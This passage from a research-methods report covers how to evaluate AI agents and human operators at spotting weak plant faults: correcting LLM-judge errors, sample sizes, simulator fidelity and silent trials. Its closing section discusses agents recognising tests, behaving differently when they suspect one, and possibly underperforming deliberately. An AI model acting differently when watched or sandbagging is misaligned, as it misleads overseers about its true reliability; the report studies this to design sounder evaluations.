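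The two judges in Shin's study had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.895, but two models can make the same mistake. Judges can also favour the wrong answer, as those in the reversed-evidence experiment did when their answer key was outdated. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) found that four older judge models were generally quite sensitive to changes in an answer's formatting.

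Experts therefore need to grade a random sample of the same reports, including both leaks and twins, without seeing the judge's decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using such a sample to estimate how often the judge accepts reports that humans accept (q₁) and rejects those that humans reject (q₀). A standard correction is then

true rate = (judged rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

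A judge that is right 90 percent of the time in both respects would put agent A's hit rate at 58 percent instead of the true 60, and its false-alarm rate at 18 percent instead of the true 10. These errors alone would lower A's d′ from 1.54 to 1.12. The correction recovers the true rates.

Each agent needs its own sample of expert grades, since an LLM judge may grade one agent's style more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can reverse their ranking while making the result look highly certain.

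### How many cases are enough?

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show mathematically why more runs of the same cases cannot replace new ones. If an agent attempts M independent cases N times each, the variance of its average success rate is

[τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ)/N] / M

Here ρ is the agent's chance of success on a particular case, and τ² is how much that chance varies between cases. Running each case more times shrinks only the second term, while adding cases shrinks both.

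Suppose an agent catches 60 percent of leaks on average, and its chance of catching one varies between incidents with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Ten runs of each of eight incidents give a standard error of 11.5 points. Unlimited runs of the same eight would reduce it only to 10.6, while one run of each of 80 different incidents would reduce it to 5.5.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. They can distinguish an agent that always catches the same 60 percent of leaks from one that catches each leak 60 percent of the time. Only the second would benefit much from trying again. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends making this distinction with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks.

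Different versions of one incident are not independent either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) roughly corrects for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions per incident and r is the correlation between their results. With eight versions of each of eight incidents and a correlation of 0.3, the 64 cases are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a more exact method, which calculates the standard error directly from the grouped results.

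Even a perfect score leaves the true miss rate uncertain. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule to surgeons that also applies here. If something has not happened in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. An agent that misses nothing in 60 independent cases could therefore have a true miss rate as high as about 5 percent. If the 60 cases were ten runs of each of six incidents, and the agent did the same thing in every run of an incident, only six cases would be independent and the exact limit would be 39 percent.

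The test needs far more normal cases when anomalies are rare. If one case in 1,000 is anomalous, A would have to flag no more than about 0.06 percent of normal cases for half of its alarms to be real. Showing this at 95 percent confidence would take about 5,000 independent normal cases with no false alarms. Fortunately, a plant has many more records of healthy pumps than of leaking ones.

### Comparing an agent with a few experts

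A study may have only five experienced operators, with a few cases each. Some will catch every leak or raise no false alarms, and their d′ cannot be calculated because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common fix, which is to add 0.5 to every operator's numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to their numbers of leaks and twins.

Pooling the operators' answers avoids most of these extreme values but can understate the experts' sensitivity. If A and B were two operators who judged equal numbers of cases, their pooled rates would be 75 and 25 percent, which gives a d′ of 1.35 although each has a d′ of 1.54. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues instead for a multilevel model, which estimates each person's sensitivity and criterion using the whole group's results. With five people, though, even this model gives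 only a rough idea of how much experts differ.

Researchers should show the hit and false-alarm rates of each of the five human operators next to the agent's. If the agent scores below all five, that is only weak evidence that it is worse than operators in general, because a sixth operator from the same population would have a one-in-six chance of scoring below the other five.

The agent and the operators should judge the same cases, so that researchers can see which anomalies the operators catch and the agent misses. Researchers should leave out one operator at a time, select the leaks that most of the others who saw them caught, and compare the agent with the operator left out. Testing only the agent on cases that the operators caught would be unfair, because some of those catches will have been lucky. The twins should stay in the comparison, since otherwise an agent could match the operators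 by reporting every pump.

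## What can a simulator test, and what does it leave out?

A test built around the leak in P-2 needs either old records or a simulator, because no company would damage a working pump to run it. A simulator can reproduce the readings that a fault causes, but it usually leaves out other cues that experienced operators use, such as the sound of the machinery and recent repairs.

### Full-scope simulators, simplified simulators and software environments

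Simulator fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real system's behaviour, appearance and working conditions. A full-scope simulator models the whole plant and reproduces its control room, and companies use it to train operators. Research using these simulators is slow and expensive. *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* explains that even organisations that can afford one struggle to recruit enough licensed operators, because operators have little time to spare from their own plants.

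Simplified simulators let researchers test students instead. The best known in this field is Rancor, which represents a small 30-megawatt reactor on one screen. People with no expertise can learn to run it competently within an hour, according to *Applications of the rancor microworld nuclear power plant simulator* (Lew, Ulrich and colleagues, 2017).

Simplified simulators leave out some kinds of work. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) lists 22 types of task that researchers can observe in a full-scope simulator. The researchers could observe 12 of these in Rancor and 16 in the more complicated Compact Nuclear Simulator. They could observe people judging a trend in both, but they could not observe people checking whether a reading was abnormal or combining several pieces of information in either simulator.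 These are two of the tasks closest to noticing a weak anomaly.

A full-scope simulator doesn't guarantee a test of noticing either. In training records from South Korean full-scope simulators, operators had 1,594 opportunities to check a reading for abnormality and made no errors. But an error meant departing from procedures or normal practice. The figure is therefore good evidence that trained crews make the checks they are supposed to make, but little evidence about whether they notice things nobody told them to check.

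AI agents usually work in a software environment, where tools return text, tables or images. Some of these environments simulate a physical process, like the one at the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, and others return stored readings. The environment can be very realistic when the job itself is software, because an agent fixing a bug can work on the real program. Even then, it may leave out the colleagues, old complaints and half-finished repairs that surround the program in a real workplace.

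### Dangerous faults, known causes and repeated runs

*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes an experiment that nobody could run on a working reactor. On a full-scope simulator in Idaho, the researchers made valves open or stick so that the simulated reactor lost coolant. In some runs they also made the indicators falsely show normal readings, as the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility had done in 2010 to keep operators from intervening.

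Two experienced operators worked as a crew over three days. They kept the reactor core cool in every run, with help from automatic safety systems. Afterwards, still unaware of the experiment's purpose, they mentioned that some indicators had seemed wrong, and joked about one run that "it could be a cyber-attack". One crew is far too few to show how well operators detect falsified readings, but the researchers could check the crew's suspicions because they knew which readings were false and when each fault had begun. In one type of scenario, two valves opened over 20 seconds and then locked. With real plant records, someone has to work out afterwards when the trouble started.

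Repeating a run is hard because a crew's actions change what happens next. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, a series of experiments by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, note that operators can reach a good outcome in many ways. The researchers made the runs more alike by having one of their own team play the supervisor. An AI agent's runs also diverge once it takes different actions, but researchers can save the simulator's state and restart from it as often as they like.

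A simulator also responds to what an investigator does. The Brazilian crew who raised the reactor's power to test a doubtful instrument could have done the same in a good simulator, but not in a recording. An agent that works from recorded data can get only the measurements that somebody took at the time.

### Monitoring for unanticipated events

A simulator can also show whether people notice more when the same plant's data is displayed differently. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested this at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Six licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor identical to their own plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the researchers scored only the turbine operators because the new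 displays covered only the turbine side of the plant.

The operators used three kinds of display:

- **Traditional:** computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, laid out as diagrams of the equipment.
- **Advanced:** the same diagrams with small trend graphs and some other graphics.
- **Ecological:** displays based on an analysis of how the plant works, with graphics designed to make that information easy to take in. The aim was to help operators cope with any event, including ones the designers had not anticipated.

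Each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. The first alarm came five to ten minutes into each scenario, and the crew then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. Specialists had listed in advance what a good operator would do. During each run, a specialist watched the operators and awarded up to three points for each item on the list. The researchers then adjusted the average score for how difficult the operators had found the work.

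The ecological displays gave a marked advantage only before the first alarm, and only for faults that the procedures did not cover. Otherwise, the three displays produced similar scores. A pattern this strong would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time if the displays made no difference. Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to continue after the alarm. They suggest that by then operators were mostly carrying out planned actions, using controls that worked the same way with every display.

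Only six turbine operators took part, and each met each combination of display and fault type once, so one bad session could noticeably shift an average. The scoring also gave credit for useful activity and did not count false alarms, so the ecological displays may have helped operators tell a fault from normal variation, or may just have led them to check more.

The output of an agent's tools is in effect its display, so the result gives researchers a reason to try more than one format. Any difference between formats may appear only with unfamiliar faults and before the alarm. Lau and colleagues would probably have concluded that the displays were equally good if they had used only familiar faults or scored only what happened after the alarm.

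### Measuring expertise on a reduced system

If students and operators score alike on a simplified simulator, the simulator may have removed the parts of the job where experience helps. *The Development and Evaluation of Attention and Situation Awareness Measures* (Ulrich, 2017) compared psychology students with eight operators on Rancor. The operators ran a university steam plant, not a nuclear one, so they knew about boilers and control screens but had never worked on a system quite like Rancor.

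After two practice trials, everyone completed four trials in which they started the simulated reactor, generated electricity and dealt with a fault. The two groups earned almost the same revenue overall. The operators did worse on the first trial and then caught up. Ulrich thinks they had brought assumptions from their own plant that did not hold in Rancor. The evidence for this is thin, because the groups differed significantly on only one performance measure, the time needed to reach one stage of the start-up. The operators were slower on that measure over the four trials as a whole, which doesn't show that the gap was confined to the first.

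Ulrich also paused each trial three times, hid the screen and asked about the state of the plant. The operators were better at reporting whether readings were rising, falling or steady. They were no better overall at recalling the values, although they did better on the turbine, the most complicated part of the plant, once it was running. Both groups divided their attention between the parts of the screen in much the same way, so the operators seem to have learned more from what they looked at. A score based only on revenue would not have shown that the operators were better at tracking trends, the advantage most relevant to detecting a slow fault.

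Pausing a simulator to ask questions may change what people notice. In *Nuclear Reactor Control Room Simulators*, a review of the research, Theureau (2000) argues that the interruption radically changes how operators are involved in the situation. In a follow-up with 12 students, Ulrich found no significant loss of revenue from the pauses. This only partly answers the concern, because a question about steam pressure could make people watch it more closely without changing revenue. With an AI agent, researchers can avoid this problem by copying its run at the pause, questioning the copy, and letting the original continue without the question.

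*Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* reports a study by Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) in which nuclear professionals outperformed students on the Rancor simulator. The 20 professionals, nearly all of them licensed operators, made about 6 errors per 1,000 tasks, while the 20 nuclear engineering students made about 9. The professionals also reported a lower workload and rated their own awareness of the situation higher. Both groups had written procedures, and departing from them counted as an error, so the study mainly tested how accurately people followed instructions.

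The gap was wider on the more complicated simulator. Park and colleagues (2024) analysed a database of results from 36 licensed operators and 36 students. The following rates come from their error counts.

| Simulator | Students' errors per 1,000 tasks | Operators' errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rancor | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | 9.5 | 3.0 |

The students did about equally well on both simulators, while the operators made less than half as many errors on the more realistic one. The scenarios also differed, so complexity may not be the only reason. One of the clearest differences between the groups was in identifying the plant's overall state, a task Rancor cannot test. The students made 9 errors in 30 opportunities, and the operators made none in 30.

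Hughes and colleagues accepted a similar restriction when they trained university students as reactor operators. The students lacked the knowledge to solve unfamiliar problems, so the researchers gave them only tasks that relied on rules and practised skills. Detection was the hardest of the three kinds of task and produced the highest workload. The researchers later tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator to check whether the findings still held.

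Theureau argues that researchers cannot understand a complex control room by studying its parts separately, because important phenomena may appear only in the whole. He recommends observing real work first, then building simpler situations that keep what mattered. On this view, a designer should start with the cues operators use and remove only what those cues do not depend on. A simplified version of P-2 could omit most of the plant's other pumps, but not the shift log or the valve's usual range.

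An AI agent that matches experienced operators on a reduced system has therefore matched people who cannot use part of their expertise. The operators may know a great deal about reactors, but they don't have years of experience with the one the researchers invented. To find out whether the agent can replace experience with a particular plant, researchers need operators working on a simulator of their own plant, as at Halden, or records from that plant.

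### Six things that simulators leave out

Researchers could recover some of what is missing by building a higher-fidelity simulator, replaying recorded data from a real plant, or running a silent trial. In a silent trial, the agent receives live data while the operators work as usual, and nobody in the control room sees its reports.

| What is missing | Higher fidelity | Recorded plant data | Silent trial |
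|---|---|---|---|
| Smells, sounds and vibration | Helps if designers know which ones matter | Helps only if a sensor or person recorded them | Helps only if the plant has suitable sensors or notes |
| Repairs and faulty sensors | Helps if someone writes a realistic history | Helps if the maintenance records are included | Helps |
| Background noise | Helps partly | Helps | Helps |
| Long uneventful periods | Doesn't help without longer sessions | Helps | Helps |
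| Faults that no designer imagined | Helps a little | Helps with faults that people later found | Helps, but slowly |
| Not expecting a fault | Doesn't help | Helps if faults are rare in the data | Helps most |

**Smells, sounds and vibration.** Even full-scope simulators get some physical cues wrong. The alarms in the Idaho simulator confused the crew because they did not sound from the panel that needed attention, whereas those in the crew's own control room would have. Better loudspeakers could fix that, but designers reproduce only the sounds they think matter. One operator was helped by the clicking counters at the reactor panel but could not explain how he knew where to look, so a designer who relied on interviews might have left the clicking out. A silent trial would not let an agent smell burning wire, but it could show how often operators catch a fault through their senses before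 the agent has any sign of it. That would help a company decide whether to install more sensors.

A simulated plant has no history of repairs and faulty sensors, such as a gauge that has read high for months, unless someone writes one. Designers could break a few instruments and write matching work orders, but the invented history is likely to be too tidy. In real records, the only mention of a broken gauge may be a vague note from three weeks earlier. Recorded plant data would include such notes if the company released its logs and work orders along with the readings. Operators might also remember history that isn't in the records, and an agent that performed badly without it might need better records more than better judgement.

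**Background noise.** In a real plant, a significant reading appears among many that do not matter, and simplified simulators remove most of those. Ulrich acknowledges that people could scan Rancor's whole screen quickly, so they never had to neglect one reading to check another. Adding random variation to each sensor would make the readings look more natural, but it would not reproduce a real disturbance, such as a harmless maintenance test that moves a dozen readings at once. Recorded data includes these disturbances without anyone having to think of them.

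**Long uneventful periods.** At Halden, trouble came within ten minutes. An operator may work for weeks without a comparable event, but researchers can hardly pay crews to sit in a simulator that long. Longer tests are more practical with an AI agent, which can go through a month of recorded readings much faster than the plant produced them. The agent may not get bored, but it can run out of room for old readings, or rely on its own summary of last week that omits a detail that later matters. A test lasting ten simulated minutes cannot reveal either failure.

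Simulators are poorly suited to testing whether an agent notices faults that no designer imagined. The plant's procedures didn't cover the "unanticipated" faults at Halden, but the researchers had chosen those faults and specialists had written down the best response. A detailed physical model can produce some surprises, for instance when two ordinary faults interact, but it can't produce a fault in a component it leaves out. Old records contain faults that surprised everyone at the time, but only those that somebody eventually found. False alarms are therefore hard to count. If the agent reports a pump that the records describe as healthy, it may be wrong, or it may have found a fault that everyone else missed. Researchers would have to inspect a random sample of the equipment it reports, and some of the equipment it doesn't.

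A simulator test may not show how operators work when they don't expect a fault. Adams and colleagues added runs with other malfunctions so that the operators could not anticipate which fault they would meet. But every run in the main experiment contained a malfunction, so the operators could still expect trouble. The operators admitted that they spent the first day trying to diagnose what was happening and later switched to following procedures, as they would at work. Expecting a fault can therefore change how people work, as well as how much evidence they need before raising an alarm.

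Adams and colleagues recommend recruitment materials that give operators no preconceptions about a study's purpose. Including sessions in which nothing goes wrong would also help. Hiding a few test cases in normal work, as researchers did with the old mammograms, is more convincing, but a company could not safely feed false readings to the crew of a working reactor. In a silent trial, operators have the same expectations as on an ordinary shift, and the agent can have the same instructions and data as it would in use.

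### Problems with recordings and silent trials

Recorded data can reveal what the operators suspected. Suppose an operator at the plant becomes uneasy about P-2 on day 4 and asks a colleague to measure the bearing's vibration, and the request appears in the log. An agent that reports P-2 on day 5 may have noticed the leak or only the operator's concern. Researchers should therefore record when someone first investigated each fault and score the agent only on what it reported before then. They should do the same in a silent trial, where the agent can also see what the operators do.

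Silent trials are slow because serious faults are rare. If a plant had two leaking seals a year, researchers who wanted to observe 30 would need to run the trial there for 15 years, or at 15 such plants for one year. Researchers can test the agent on simulated faults, particularly the most dangerous ones, rather than wait for enough real ones, and use the silent trial to measure how many needless warnings the agent raises in an ordinary week.

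The researchers must also decide in advance when to tell the operators what the agent has reported. If the agent reports a leak that could injure a worker, they cannot file the report and wait. An engineer outside the control room could read the reports and pass on any that seem urgent. This would cut short some of the comparisons between the agent and the operators, so the researchers should count those cases separately and not drop them.

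### When the agent recognises the test

An AI agent may infer from artificial details that it is being tested. For example, the random variation in the readings may be too regular, or every log entry may be relevant. The simulated plant may also appear in the model's training data, as the Tennessee Eastman process probably does. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary.

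People recognise tests too. The two operators in Idaho wondered during a few runs whether someone was manipulating the indicators, and one scenario reminded them of the Three Mile Island accident, which the researchers had based it on. But the operators knew from the start that they were in a simulator. An agent may not be told this, and researchers may not know which runs it believed were real.

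An agent that suspects it is being tested could score too high or too low. It may look harder for a hidden problem and report weaker signs than it would at work, or it may treat the leak as fictional and see no reason to warn anyone.

Suppose an agent reports 70 percent of simulated faults. In half of the runs, its reasoning mentions that the plant may not be real. It reports 85 percent of the faults in those runs and 55 percent in the others. The 55 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for real work. An obvious fault may both make the agent suspicious and be easier to detect, so the two groups of runs are not directly comparable. The agent may also have recognised the test in some runs without mentioning it.

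Researchers could get a better answer by running an experiment with the same simulated leak, varying only the details that might reveal the test, for instance by replacing invented equipment names with realistic ones. If the agent then reports fewer leaks and fewer harmless twins, it probably reports more readily when it suspects a test. Researchers could also train a simple program to tell simulated records from real ones. If the program succeeds easily, the agent may be able to tell them apart too, and the designers could fix the features that the program relies on.

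Failures can be informative even when the agent recognises that it is being tested. An agent that misses a leak while searching for a planted fault is unlikely to notice one during routine work, unless it is deliberately performing badly. Success is harder to interpret, because the agent may not search as hard when it believes it is monitoring a real plant. Before relying on a high simulator score, a company should check whether the agent also catches comparable faults in recorded data and in a silent trial.
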